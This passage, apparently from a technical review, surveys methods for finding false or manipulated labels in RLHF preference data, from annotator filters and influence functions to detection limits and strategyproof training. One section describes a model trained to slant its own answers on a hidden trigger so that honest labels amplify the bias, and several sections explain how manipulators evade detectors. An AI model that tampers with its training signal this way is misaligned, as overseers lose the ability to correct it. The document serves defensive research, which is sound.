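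Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of annotators. Beyond that, every filter eventually moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators, and the filters generally also narrowed the range of opinion. The limit protects dissenters but leaves most spammers in place. Five per cent is about six people in one dataset and ten in the other, so even a filter that removed only spammers would leave 13 of 19 in the first and 30 of 40 in the second.

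The study is also the most direct test of the low-variance signal on paid annotators. Most of the spammers gave answers as varied as everyone else's. The minority who stood out gave the fixed answers mentioned earlier, which made them less random than honest annotators, while many filters look for annotators who are more random.

The team confirmed the weakness by adding artificial spammers. All three filters did well against spammers who answered at random. Against spammers who always gave the most common answer, MACE was perfect on DICES-350 but failed on the Mechanical Turk data, and the other two filters did poorly on both datasets.

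Agreement is a poor guide here. Suppose 70% of honest people answer "no" to each question. A spammer who always answers "no" agrees with a typical honest person 70% of the time, while two typical honest people, answering independently, agree only 58% of the time. A sincere dissenter who answers "no" 20% of the time agrees with the typical person 38% of the time. A filter based on raw agreement would therefore remove the dissenter first and the spammer last. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it was no more accurate than CrowdTruth at detecting spammers who repeat one answer.

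Repetition is therefore a better clue than randomness, but it would miss most spammers. The evidence for repetition may also be partly circular. The organisers of the original datasets used people's answer patterns, among other evidence, to identify spammers. If they treated repetition as suspicious, repetitive people would be overrepresented among the known spammers. Neither dataset contains comparisons between two chatbot answers, and nothing suggests that the spammers coordinated.

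### Filters that change the verdict

Consistency filters can distort the labels too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. They studied two datasets with ratings on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

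The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so removing inconsistent raters to improve data quality also made the dataset's verdicts about harm stricter. If the inconsistency were pure noise, removing those raters would have left the average harm rating roughly unchanged.

The scale may explain part of that difference. A rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will look both strict and reliable. The 18.6% figure also doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong. The paper leaves open whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

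Employers probably can't avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring different people. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

A consistency filter can also increase the influence of manipulators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are manipulators who apply one slanted rule every time, and a filter removes the less consistent half of the honest raters but none of the manipulators. The manipulators' share of raters then rises from 5% to 9.5%.

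### When a whole workforce shifts

Annotators' labels can also shift together because their work has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in an annotator's condition, such as one caused by stress. The shift becomes a confound when it affects the preferences the annotator records. For example, people who move from labelling disturbing material to comparing ordinary answers might start to favour the more comforting reply.

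If such effects differed randomly from person to person, they would tend to cancel out over many labels. A shift in one direction would not. Suppose annotators under strain supply 30% of the labels and choose the more comforting answer 70% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. It then wins

$$0.3\times 70\% + 0.7\times 50\% = 56\%$$

of comparisons. Collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would measure the 56% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 50%.

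Shared conditions also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. If $n$ annotators judge the same comparison and any two of their labels have a correlation of $\rho$, the labels contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 annotators and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. A statistical test that treats all 100 as independent will therefore be far too ready to call a shift suspicious.

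This is still a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. It proposes an audit with five testable predictions and a pilot study that would look for an intensely validating emotional style in the answers of publicly available models. Finding that style would be weak evidence about the annotators, because other parts of training could produce it.

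An attacker could also manipulate labels by changing the instructions annotators follow. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, *Business Insider* found that Scale AI kept confidential instructions for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit. An outsider who changed a sentence about what counts as a good answer could, in theory, slant the work of hundreds of honest annotators, whose devices, locations and response times would all look normal.

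An employer could tell these causes apart by comparing the same annotators' labels before and after a change in their work. If a general preference for comforting answers appeared after distressing tasks and faded after a break, that would suggest working conditions caused it. Working conditions would less easily explain a preference for one company's products that persisted through every change of task. The comparison requires records of each person's previous tasks, workload and breaks, which preference datasets usually lack.

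## Experiments on finding false labels inside a dataset

A developer can search a dataset for false labels without a record of who gave each one, using only the texts, the labels and a reward model. Wu's statistical comparison could show that two sets of labels differed, but not which labels were false. Other methods score each label, so the developer can inspect the most suspicious ones or leave them out of training. In experiments with planted labels, these methods worked best when the researchers already knew which bias to look for.

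### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training label helps or harms a reward model on a small trusted set, meaning comparisons whose labels the developer has good reason to believe. The direct way to find out would be to remove one label, retrain the model, test it again, and repeat this for every label. The influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. For a label $d$,

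$$\mathcal I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the label's loss, which determines how the label changes the model's parameters. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, so its inverse gives more weight to changes that raise the loss on the other labels only slightly. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. A positive result means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted set, so the label is suspicious.

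Suppose a very simple reward model gives an answer $w$ points for every 100 words, and $w$ is currently 0. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other. The trusted set is a single comparison that the shorter answer won. Its gradient is 0.5, the gradient of a training label for a longer answer is −0.5, and the Hessian is 0.25. The influence of that training label is

$$-\,0.5\times\frac{1}{0.25}\times(-0.5)=+1,$$

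while a label for a shorter answer gets −1. An honest label for a longer answer gets the same +1 as a false one, because length is all this model measures. A real reward model can use other features of the text, but some of the same confusion remains.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. (This is Taywon Min, not the Min of the vote-rigging study.) They made the longer answer win in a fifth of the comparisons, which flipped 984 labels (6.56%). In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more flattering answer, using flattery scores from two language models. They then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on the altered data.

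For length, the trusted set was 2,629 comparisons that the shorter answer had won. For flattery, it was 171 comparisons that the less flattering answer had won. The table gives the AUC of each detector, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Detector | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
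| Distance from the trusted set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. But an AUC of 0.8 still means many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 80% of the planted length labels, the false positive rate was 33.6%. That is 787 correct flags and about 4,700 wrong ones, a precision of 14%. For flattery, the false positive rate at 80% recall was 51%, and the precision works out to about 6%, compared with 4% for picking labels at random. A reviewer can use the scores to decide where to start, but deleting every flagged label would also remove a third to a half of the genuine ones.

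The contents of the trusted set mattered much more than its size. When Min and colleagues used comparisons that the longer answer had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, so the method usually scored honest labels as more suspicious than planted ones. A trusted set of 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, again ones that the shorter answer had won, gave 0.620, which the team attributes to differences between the two datasets. Results stopped improving at about 50 trusted comparisons for length and 100 for flattery.

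The team also tried the method on the original labels, with nothing planted. Four people, two of them authors, rejudged the 100 labels the method rated most suspicious for length, without seeing the original choices. They disagreed with 47, agreed with 38 and called 15 a tie. Among 100 labels picked at random, they disagreed with 13. The method therefore finds questionable labels in real data, though this test can't show why annotators gave them.

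Correcting labels can overshoot. When the team flipped the most suspicious 6.56% of labels, the reward model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on comparisons where the preferred answer was shorter, and fell from 44.9% to 40.8% where it was longer. Flipping 50% more labels changed these accuracies to 64.1% and 38.1%, so the model favoured short answers more than the one trained on the original labels did (58.5% and 41.8%). A developer who doesn't know how many labels are false could therefore replace one bias with its opposite. The accuracies are also strangely low, since even the model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time across both groups, no better than guessing.

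### Features inside the reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for labels that affect safety by examining what happens inside a reward model. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to answers, to break the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features. Each feature $i$ gets a contrast score,

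$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activity in winning answers, $h_i^-$ is its total activity in losing ones, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-contrast features were to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the top rating.

To score a comparison, SAFER adds up the activity of the safe features in the winning answer, subtracts the activity of the unsafe features, and divides by the answer's length. It then subtracts the same figure for the losing answer. A low score suggests that the less safe answer won.

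Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's result on a public safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 for the smaller model and 94.3 for the larger. The gains from removing the lowest-scoring comparisons are modest, and differences of about a point may be chance, since flipping 0.5% of the labels at random also raised the smaller model's result, to 93.2.

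The features can be used to find labels that matter. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 0.5% of labels with the highest scores, about 500 of them, the smaller model's safety result fell to 83.1, while its result on ordinary chat barely changed. They measured the retrained models but not how many planted flips could be found using the scores. Flipping a label swaps the two answers in the formula, which reverses the sign of the score and moves the label from the top of the list to the bottom, so these flips would be easy to find with the same 32 features. A real defender, however, would have to learn the features from data that already contained the false labels, which could distort the contrast scores.

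A safety filter also has to account for what annotators were asked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, one of SAFER's two datasets. GPT-4o-mini rated the winning answer unsafe in 82.2% of them, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers even when both were harmful. A filter that checked only whether the winner was safe would flag most of these honest labels. SAFER reduces the problem by comparing the two answers.

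### Score gaps and committees

The simplest filter flags labels with a low score gap, which is negative when the reward model scores the losing answer above the winner.

The filter fails if the manipulation has already worked. In the earlier example, 24 flips left 49 labels for Ramaphosa and 51 for Zuma. A model that fits those labels scores the Zuma answer slightly higher, so the 24 false labels have positive gaps and the 49 honest labels for Ramaphosa have negative ones. The filter would then remove honest labels and keep the false ones.

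The score-gap filter did poorly even with a smaller share of false labels. In Min and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's confidence in a label depends only on the score gap, so ranking labels by confidence gives the same order as this filter. That ranking had an AUC of 0.616 for length and 0.585 for flattery. Wu also found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 in a clean model to 0.39 in one trained with half its labels flipped, so a low gap in a damaged model may show little more than that the label preferred the shorter answer.

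Developers can train several models on the same data and average their gaps to reduce the effect of chance in any one training run. Labels the models disagree on are probably close calls. But if all the models learn the same planted preference, they will agree with the false labels.

A committee of reference models trained on other data avoids that problem. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had eight leading public reward models score the answers in HH-RLHF, and counted how many agreed with each label:

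| Models that agreed with the label | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| None | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 37.07% |

More than 25% of the labels therefore had low or no agreement with the committee. To find out why, three people rejudged 160 comparisons, 40 from each row, and explained their choices. Of the labels that they and all eight models rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. In one, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. In another 18%, the question was a matter of taste or people applied different standards. In the remaining 18%, both answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant, and the original annotators had to pick one anyway.

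Low agreement has so many ordinary causes that it isn't evidence of manipulation, though a deliberately false label would look the same. Agreement was low or absent for 39% of labels on harmlessness comparisons and 21% of those on helpfulness comparisons, which fits the finding that many harmlessness comparisons offered two bad answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, far above Wu's 10–15%, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

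So much ordinary disagreement makes a committee a poor detector of rare manipulation. If 0.5% of a dataset's labels were planted and the committee rejected all of them, along with 26% of the honest labels, only about 2% of the labels it rejected would be planted.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a committee of six reward models. They trained Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset with DPO and used another reward model to score its answers. A higher score is better, and scores are comparable only within a column:

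| Labels changed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest score gaps, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest score gaps, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Rejected by the whole committee, removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Rejected by a majority, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Rejected by a majority, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

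Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected worked best on all four datasets, and removing labels was usually better than flipping them. The score-gap results somewhat overstate how well that method works, because Yeh and Li tried four cut-offs from 10% to 40% and reported the best. Removing only the labels that the whole committee rejected did very poorly on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is hard to explain because the majority rule removes those same labels and more.

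A better model doesn't show that a filter found false labels. One method ignored the labels, kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, and scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF, beating most of the label filters. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are false, so the benchmark can't measure a filter's recall. A committee of reward models may also score well partly because the scores come from another reward model.

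### When the model causes the slant

Honest annotators can produce labels that look manipulated if the model being trained puts a bias in its better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. When a prompt contained "can you", the model's helpful, safe answers kept mentioning AI, while its poor or harmful ones didn't.

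GPT-4.1 ranked the answers in place of annotators. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the resulting comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When twenty people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were similar, at 36.1% and 1.3%. After RLHF on GPT-4.1's labels, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. The effect also occurred with political propaganda and brand promotion. It is still unknown whether it arises in ordinary training, when no one builds it in.

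In the data, this closely resembles a coordinated campaign to promote the word "AI". A test that counts how often each annotator picks answers with that word would flag almost everybody, although they all chose honestly. A committee of reference models would probably flag very few of them. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred the answer without "AI" when two answers were otherwise similar. They still scored this model's answers that mentioned AI higher, because those answers were better. Closing accounts or discarding labels that disagree with the committee would therefore not solve the problem.

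Account records could help tell the two causes apart, though the study had none to test. In a campaign, some accounts would favour the word and others wouldn't, unless the manipulators controlled the whole workforce. If the model is the cause, honest accounts should favour the word to a similar degree, whatever their agency, device or start date, and the preference should disappear when the same annotators judge another model's answers. A stricter test would give the annotators pairs of equal quality that differ mainly in the suspicious word. On such pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time, whereas a manipulator would presumably keep choosing the one with it.

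The paper's own detector examines the model's answers instead of the labels:

1. Sample 512 answers to a prompt and represent each as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model.
2. Divide the answers into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half, using the reward model.
3. Use 256 of the answers to find the direction that best separates the two halves.
4. Place the other 256 along that direction and use the dip test, a statistical test for more than one peak, to check whether they form separate groups.

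The detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and only two for an ordinary one, so it can reveal that something is wrong. It was worse at identifying which prompts contained the trigger, with 44% precision and 56% recall. The 56% that the paper reports as the false positive rate is actually the share of flagged prompts that lacked the trigger. The published figures imply that about 39 prompts contained the trigger and that the detector flagged 22 of them. The other 28 flagged prompts were false alarms among about 161 prompts without the trigger, a false positive rate of about 17%.

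Hahm and colleagues suggest that the flagged prompts could also reveal the trigger, because "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in them. But "can you" appeared 28 times and "of the" appeared 27 times, so an investigator who didn't already know the trigger would need to compare the flagged prompts with the others.

If the model's answers split clearly into two groups, that suggests the model is the cause, since slanted labels alone wouldn't split the answers before training. But a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies could also produce two groups.

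Outsiders can exploit honest labels too, by altering what annotators see. In a small test reported in *The Alignment Illusion*, people preferred subtly altered images to worse alternatives in 92% of pairs, and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images as odd. A search for false labels would find nothing, because the labels recorded what people preferred.

### Unexpected biases and missing accounts

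None of these experiments tested a detector on a planted bias that the detector's designers had not anticipated. Min and colleagues planted a preference for long answers and then built a trusted set in which short answers won. Shi and colleagues selected features for safety and then measured safety. A committee can work without anyone specifying the bias in advance, but it will miss any bias that its members share. A fairer test would have one team plant a bias and another look for it without being told what it was.

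A developer could try many trusted sets, because Min and colleagues' method takes about 92 seconds to calculate influence scores for 100,000 comparisons, after about 11 hours of preparation. Checking for length, flattery and a list of brand names would be practical, though each additional check adds false alarms.

None of the studies grouped suspicious labels by account either, and Min and colleagues leave work with several labellers to future research. Grouping could make it much easier to identify dishonest annotators, even with a detector that is unreliable on single labels. The influence detector for planted length labels, for example, flagged 80% of them and 33.6% of honest labels. At those rates, an honest annotator with 300 labels would have about 101 flagged on average, while one who slanted a fifth of them would have about 129. Fewer than one honest annotator in 1,000 would reach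 129 by chance.

That calculation assumes all honest annotators have the same taste for long answers. Since tastes differ, the developer would still have to check whether the suspicious accounts shared anything else, such as an agency or a start date.

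## Mathematical limits of detection and training that tolerates false labels

Small differences between a manipulator's choices and honest ones become easier to detect as labels accumulate. Larger differences take fewer labels to detect, and a standard formula gives approximately how many are needed. When that number is too high to be practical, a developer can still try to make lying unprofitable or limit the damage from false labels.

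### How many votes a detector needs

Suppose honest users choose a certain model in 50% of the comparisons that include it, and a manipulator who supports it chooses it in 90%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each of the manipulator's comparisons gives, on average, that the account isn't honest. If $p$ is the honest share and $q$ is the manipulator's,

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

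Here it is 0.368. It would be zero if the manipulator voted exactly as honest users do.

A detector can use this by keeping a running total for each account. Each vote for the target adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and each vote against it subtracts ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. A manipulator's total rises by 0.368 per comparison on average, while an honest user's falls by 0.51. If the detector flags any account whose total reaches ln(1/α), an honest user has at most a probability of α of ever being flagged, however long they keep voting. The number of comparisons needed to catch a manipulator is therefore about

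$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

With α = 0.01, the formula gives 4.6/0.368, or about 13. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, as α gets very small, no test of this kind can do better than this formula.

Thirteen comparisons is an average, so some manipulators would take longer to catch. A test that used exactly 13 comparisons and flagged anyone who chose the target at least 12 times would catch 62% of these manipulators and wrongly flag about 0.2% of honest users.

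On a site with many models, most comparisons don't include the target. If only one vote in 50 does, and the manipulator votes honestly the rest of the time, the account needs about 625 votes. A milder slant takes far longer to detect:

| Manipulator chooses the target | Divergence | Comparisons with the target | All votes, if one in 50 includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.368 | 13 | 625 |
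| 70% | 0.082 | 56 | 2,800 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 229 | 11,400 |

Making the test stricter requires far fewer extra comparisons. A site that checks 1,000 accounts might lower α from 0.01 to 0.00001 to avoid many false alarms, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 13 to only about 31.

Detection takes more comparisons when honest users differ in taste. If some of them choose the target 70% of the time, the detector needs about 40 comparisons, rather than 13, to distinguish the manipulator from them.

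A better test cannot remove this problem. Liu and colleagues used a general inequality to show that, for any test based on $n$ labels, the false positive rate and the share of bad annotators missed must add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-nD}$. They were studying careless annotators, but the inequality holds for any two patterns of behaviour. After 100 votes by the account in the example, about two of which include the target, the two error rates must add up to at least 24%.

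### Spreading votes and pooling accounts

If the manipulator casts the same 625 votes from 25 accounts, each account casts 25 votes, and most will see the target in one comparison or none. An account needs at least eight comparisons that include the target to reach a total of 4.6, so a test that checks accounts separately will catch almost none of them.

If the site knows that the 25 accounts belong together, it can add up their totals. Evidence from independent votes is additive, so the combined total reaches 4.6 on average, as it would if a single account had cast all the votes.

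The site should group those accounts by something other than their votes, such as a shared device. If 200 groups of accounts share devices and the site tests them all with a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 1,350 pooled votes instead of 625. If it tested every possible set of 25 accounts among 1,000, the same correction would raise the number to about 16,000.

These figures assume that the site knows the target and both voting rates, and that votes are independent. Votes are often correlated, for instance among fans of a newly released model, and adding them up as if they were independent overstates the evidence that the voters are manipulators.

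Pooling also can't catch every patient manipulator. Voting for the target in 90% of 100 comparisons gives it 40 more wins than honest voting would and produces 37 units of evidence. Voting for it in 60% of 400 comparisons gives it the same 40 extra wins but produces only eight units. The manipulator needs four times as many comparisons to do the same damage, and a milder slant would leave even less evidence. Manipulators can also remove the evidence from their votes on other models by imitating honest votes, a tactic that defeated a likelihood test in the Arena simulations.

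### Collusion among reviewers

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, September 2026) tested several kinds of detector in a simulation where colluders try to hide. The setting is computer science conferences, where reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Some reviewers recruit strangers on social media to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores. Conferences don't release their bidding data, so Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom were colluding.

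They tested four families of detector. One looked for unusual bids, and another for dense blocks of bids, like the blocks that hired accounts leave on shopping sites. A third looked for cycles in which authors review each other's papers. The last looked for papers that didn't fit a reviewer's expertise, or reviews unlike the reviewer's usual writing.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Every detector was set to a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, picking reviewers at random would score 0.05. A detector that caught every colluder would score only about 0.68, because it would also flag nearly as many honest reviewers as colluders.

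| Colluders' disguise | Unusual bids | Dense blocks | Cycles | Text mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.047 |
| Genuine bids as cover | 0.000 | 0.164 | 0.322 | 0.030 |
| Favours passed around a ring | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Expertise made to match | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.085 |
| All three | 0.127 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.063 |

The highest score, 0.322, means about 37% recall and 28% precision. Against colluders who used all three disguises, the best detector scored 0.216, or about 24% recall and 20% precision. That is better than guessing, but a conference that acted on the detector's results would accuse about four honest reviewers for every colluder it caught.

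Colluders who added genuine bids as cover became easier for the cycle detector to find. Xing and Brian take this as a reason to combine several signals, since hiding from one detector can expose a colluder to another, but they didn't test a combined detector.

The scores don't carry over to preference labels, because annotators who work from a queue don't bid and have no papers of their own to trade favours over. Collusion pushed 70 honest papers out of the simulated conference but lowered the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002 standard deviations. Narrow label flips can similarly do damage while leaving a reward model's overall accuracy almost unchanged.

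The benefit of random assignment probably carries over to preference labelling too. In peer review, limiting the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper cut the best-disguised colluders' success rate from 67% to 31%, and honest reviewers' papers still matched their expertise almost as well. It also made it harder for colluders to trust each other, because they couldn't tell whether a partner who never got the paper had been unlucky or had never bid on it. Someone who bribes annotators to favour a brand similarly couldn't tell whether an annotator who says the brand never came up is lying, though one person who runs all the accounts wouldn't have this problem.

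### When lying pays

If detection is unreliable, a developer can try to remove the incentive to lie with a strategyproof training method, under which labellers never gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that two published methods for learning from several labellers aren't strategyproof.

The paper's simplest example has two labellers and two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. Ada cares only about accuracy and Bo only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both features. The other scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The method picks the answer with the highest total value:

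| | Balanced answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bo's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.0** | 0.75 |
| Ada's value if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ada's false report | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Ada gets the answer she wants by lying about a feature she doesn't care about. Her true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Bo's falls from 0.5 to 0.

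The paper also proves that one strategic labeller among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one of the two methods. This worst case depends on everyone else having weak preferences. For example, if 100 honest labellers each have a preference only a hundredth as strong as the method allows, one more labeller who claims the strongest possible preference can just outweigh them all.

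*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* adds that the extra room for manipulation created by random choices shrinks quickly as labellers become more decisive. A labeller who would honestly choose an answer 99 times in 100 can exaggerate that preference only slightly, by choosing it every time.

A strategyproof method is one in which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. With $k$ labellers, any such method can, in the worst case, produce a result only $1/k$ as good for the group as the best one available. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which shows that with three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic strategyproof rule must let one fixed voter decide every outcome. Suppose that in a group of five, this voter slightly prefers answer A to answer B, while the other four strongly prefer B. The rule picks A, and the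 group gets about a fifth of the value it could have had.

The paper's remedy accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeller.
2. Work out a range of uncertainty around each one.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average.
4. Choose the language model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

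Using the median limits how much anyone gains by exaggerating. If five labellers give warmth weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the average and the median are 1. If the last labeller claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to 20.4 and the median stays at 1.

The remaining incentive to lie shrinks slowly as each person labels more. Halving the paper's upper limit on it takes four times as many labels per person. The upper limit on lost quality also contains a term that grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubled, each person would have to supply four times as many labels to keep the term constant, bringing the total to eight times as many. Because these are upper limits, the actual incentive and loss of quality could be smaller.

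The guarantee also assumes that a labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the language model can change each feature without affecting the others. Making answers warmer, for example, must not make them longer. A median ignores how strongly people feel. If two of the five labellers strongly favour a feature and three mildly dislike it, the median follows the three.

The guarantee covers how people report but not how many accounts they have, which is its biggest gap for coordinated manipulation. If the labeller with a weight of 3 adds four more accounts that all report 3, the median rises from 1 to 3 without anyone exaggerating. Unlike an average, the median would still stop a minority of fake accounts from pushing a weight beyond the range of honest opinion.

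### Paying for honest work

Employers can also use pay to encourage honest labelling. In the model that Liu and colleagues studied, annotators decide how much care to take, and the company sees only an imperfect measure of it. One such measure comes from the repeated comparisons described earlier. If an annotator is careful with a share $\eta$ of comparisons and otherwise guesses, the two choices match with probability

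$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, someone who is careful 95% of the time matches on about 93% of repeats, and someone who is careful 80% of the time matches on 86%. The divergence formula puts the number of repeats needed to tell them apart at α = 0.01 at about 170.

Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Under both, the company does somewhat worse than if it could observe annotators' care directly. Doubling the number of checked labels roughly halves that loss under steadily rising pay, but cuts it by only about a third under a bonus. They prove that no contract reduces the loss at a faster rate than steadily rising pay does.

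This model assumes that annotators label carelessly only to save effort. A manipulator with a consistent slant would earn the top rate. The model also leaves out outside payments. If careful work earns an annotator an extra $20 a week, a $50 bribe can outweigh it.

Other schemes pay people based on how their answers compare with others'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a way to get honest opinions when nobody can check the truth directly. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they agree. If honest annotators agree 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and annotators did, a payment of one dollar per match earns them 63 cents per comparison on average, while two colluders who settle on a rule for answering beforehand earn the full dollar.

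Schemes can reward honest workers with influence as well as money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a weighting rule under which each worker gains more influence or pay over time by being truthful. It defines truthfulness for one worker at a time, so the definition doesn't cover groups that share their gains.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to weight votes from unvetted users. The method shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This could filter out random clicking, but a manipulator with a narrow target could vote sensibly on everything else, earn a high weight and then use it on the target.

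### Correcting for a known error rate

Some training methods try to limit the damage from false labels without identifying them. Noise-corrected DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that a known share $\epsilon$ of labels were flipped at random. If $z$ is the gap that the DPO loss compares and $\ell(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$ is the usual loss, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(z)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

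In the first section's example, where the gap was 1, the usual loss was 0.31 for a true label and 1.31 for a flipped one. If 10% of labels are flipped, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. Their average, with nine true labels for every flipped one, is 0.31, the same as the usual loss with no flips. The correction therefore removes the flips' effect on the average loss without identifying which labels are false.

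The cancellation depends on flips being random. If a manipulator chooses which labels to flip, the correction can amplify the harmful labels.

### Dropping the pairs that could do most harm

In October 2026, the team that had calculated the fixed effect of a flip in DPO used the same result to build a defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, gave each pair a score for how much a flip could matter:

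$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert.$$

As before, $\psi$ stands for the features of a prompt and answer, and $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO loss. A pair of answers with very different features gets a high score. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change the score, so a manipulator can't hide a pair by flipping its label. Trim-K drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Unlike influence functions, it needs no trusted labels, but it doesn't try to identify which labels are false.

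If at most $K$ of $N$ labels are false, the gradient used in training can differ from the clean one by no more than

$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{lost clean data}}+\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},$$

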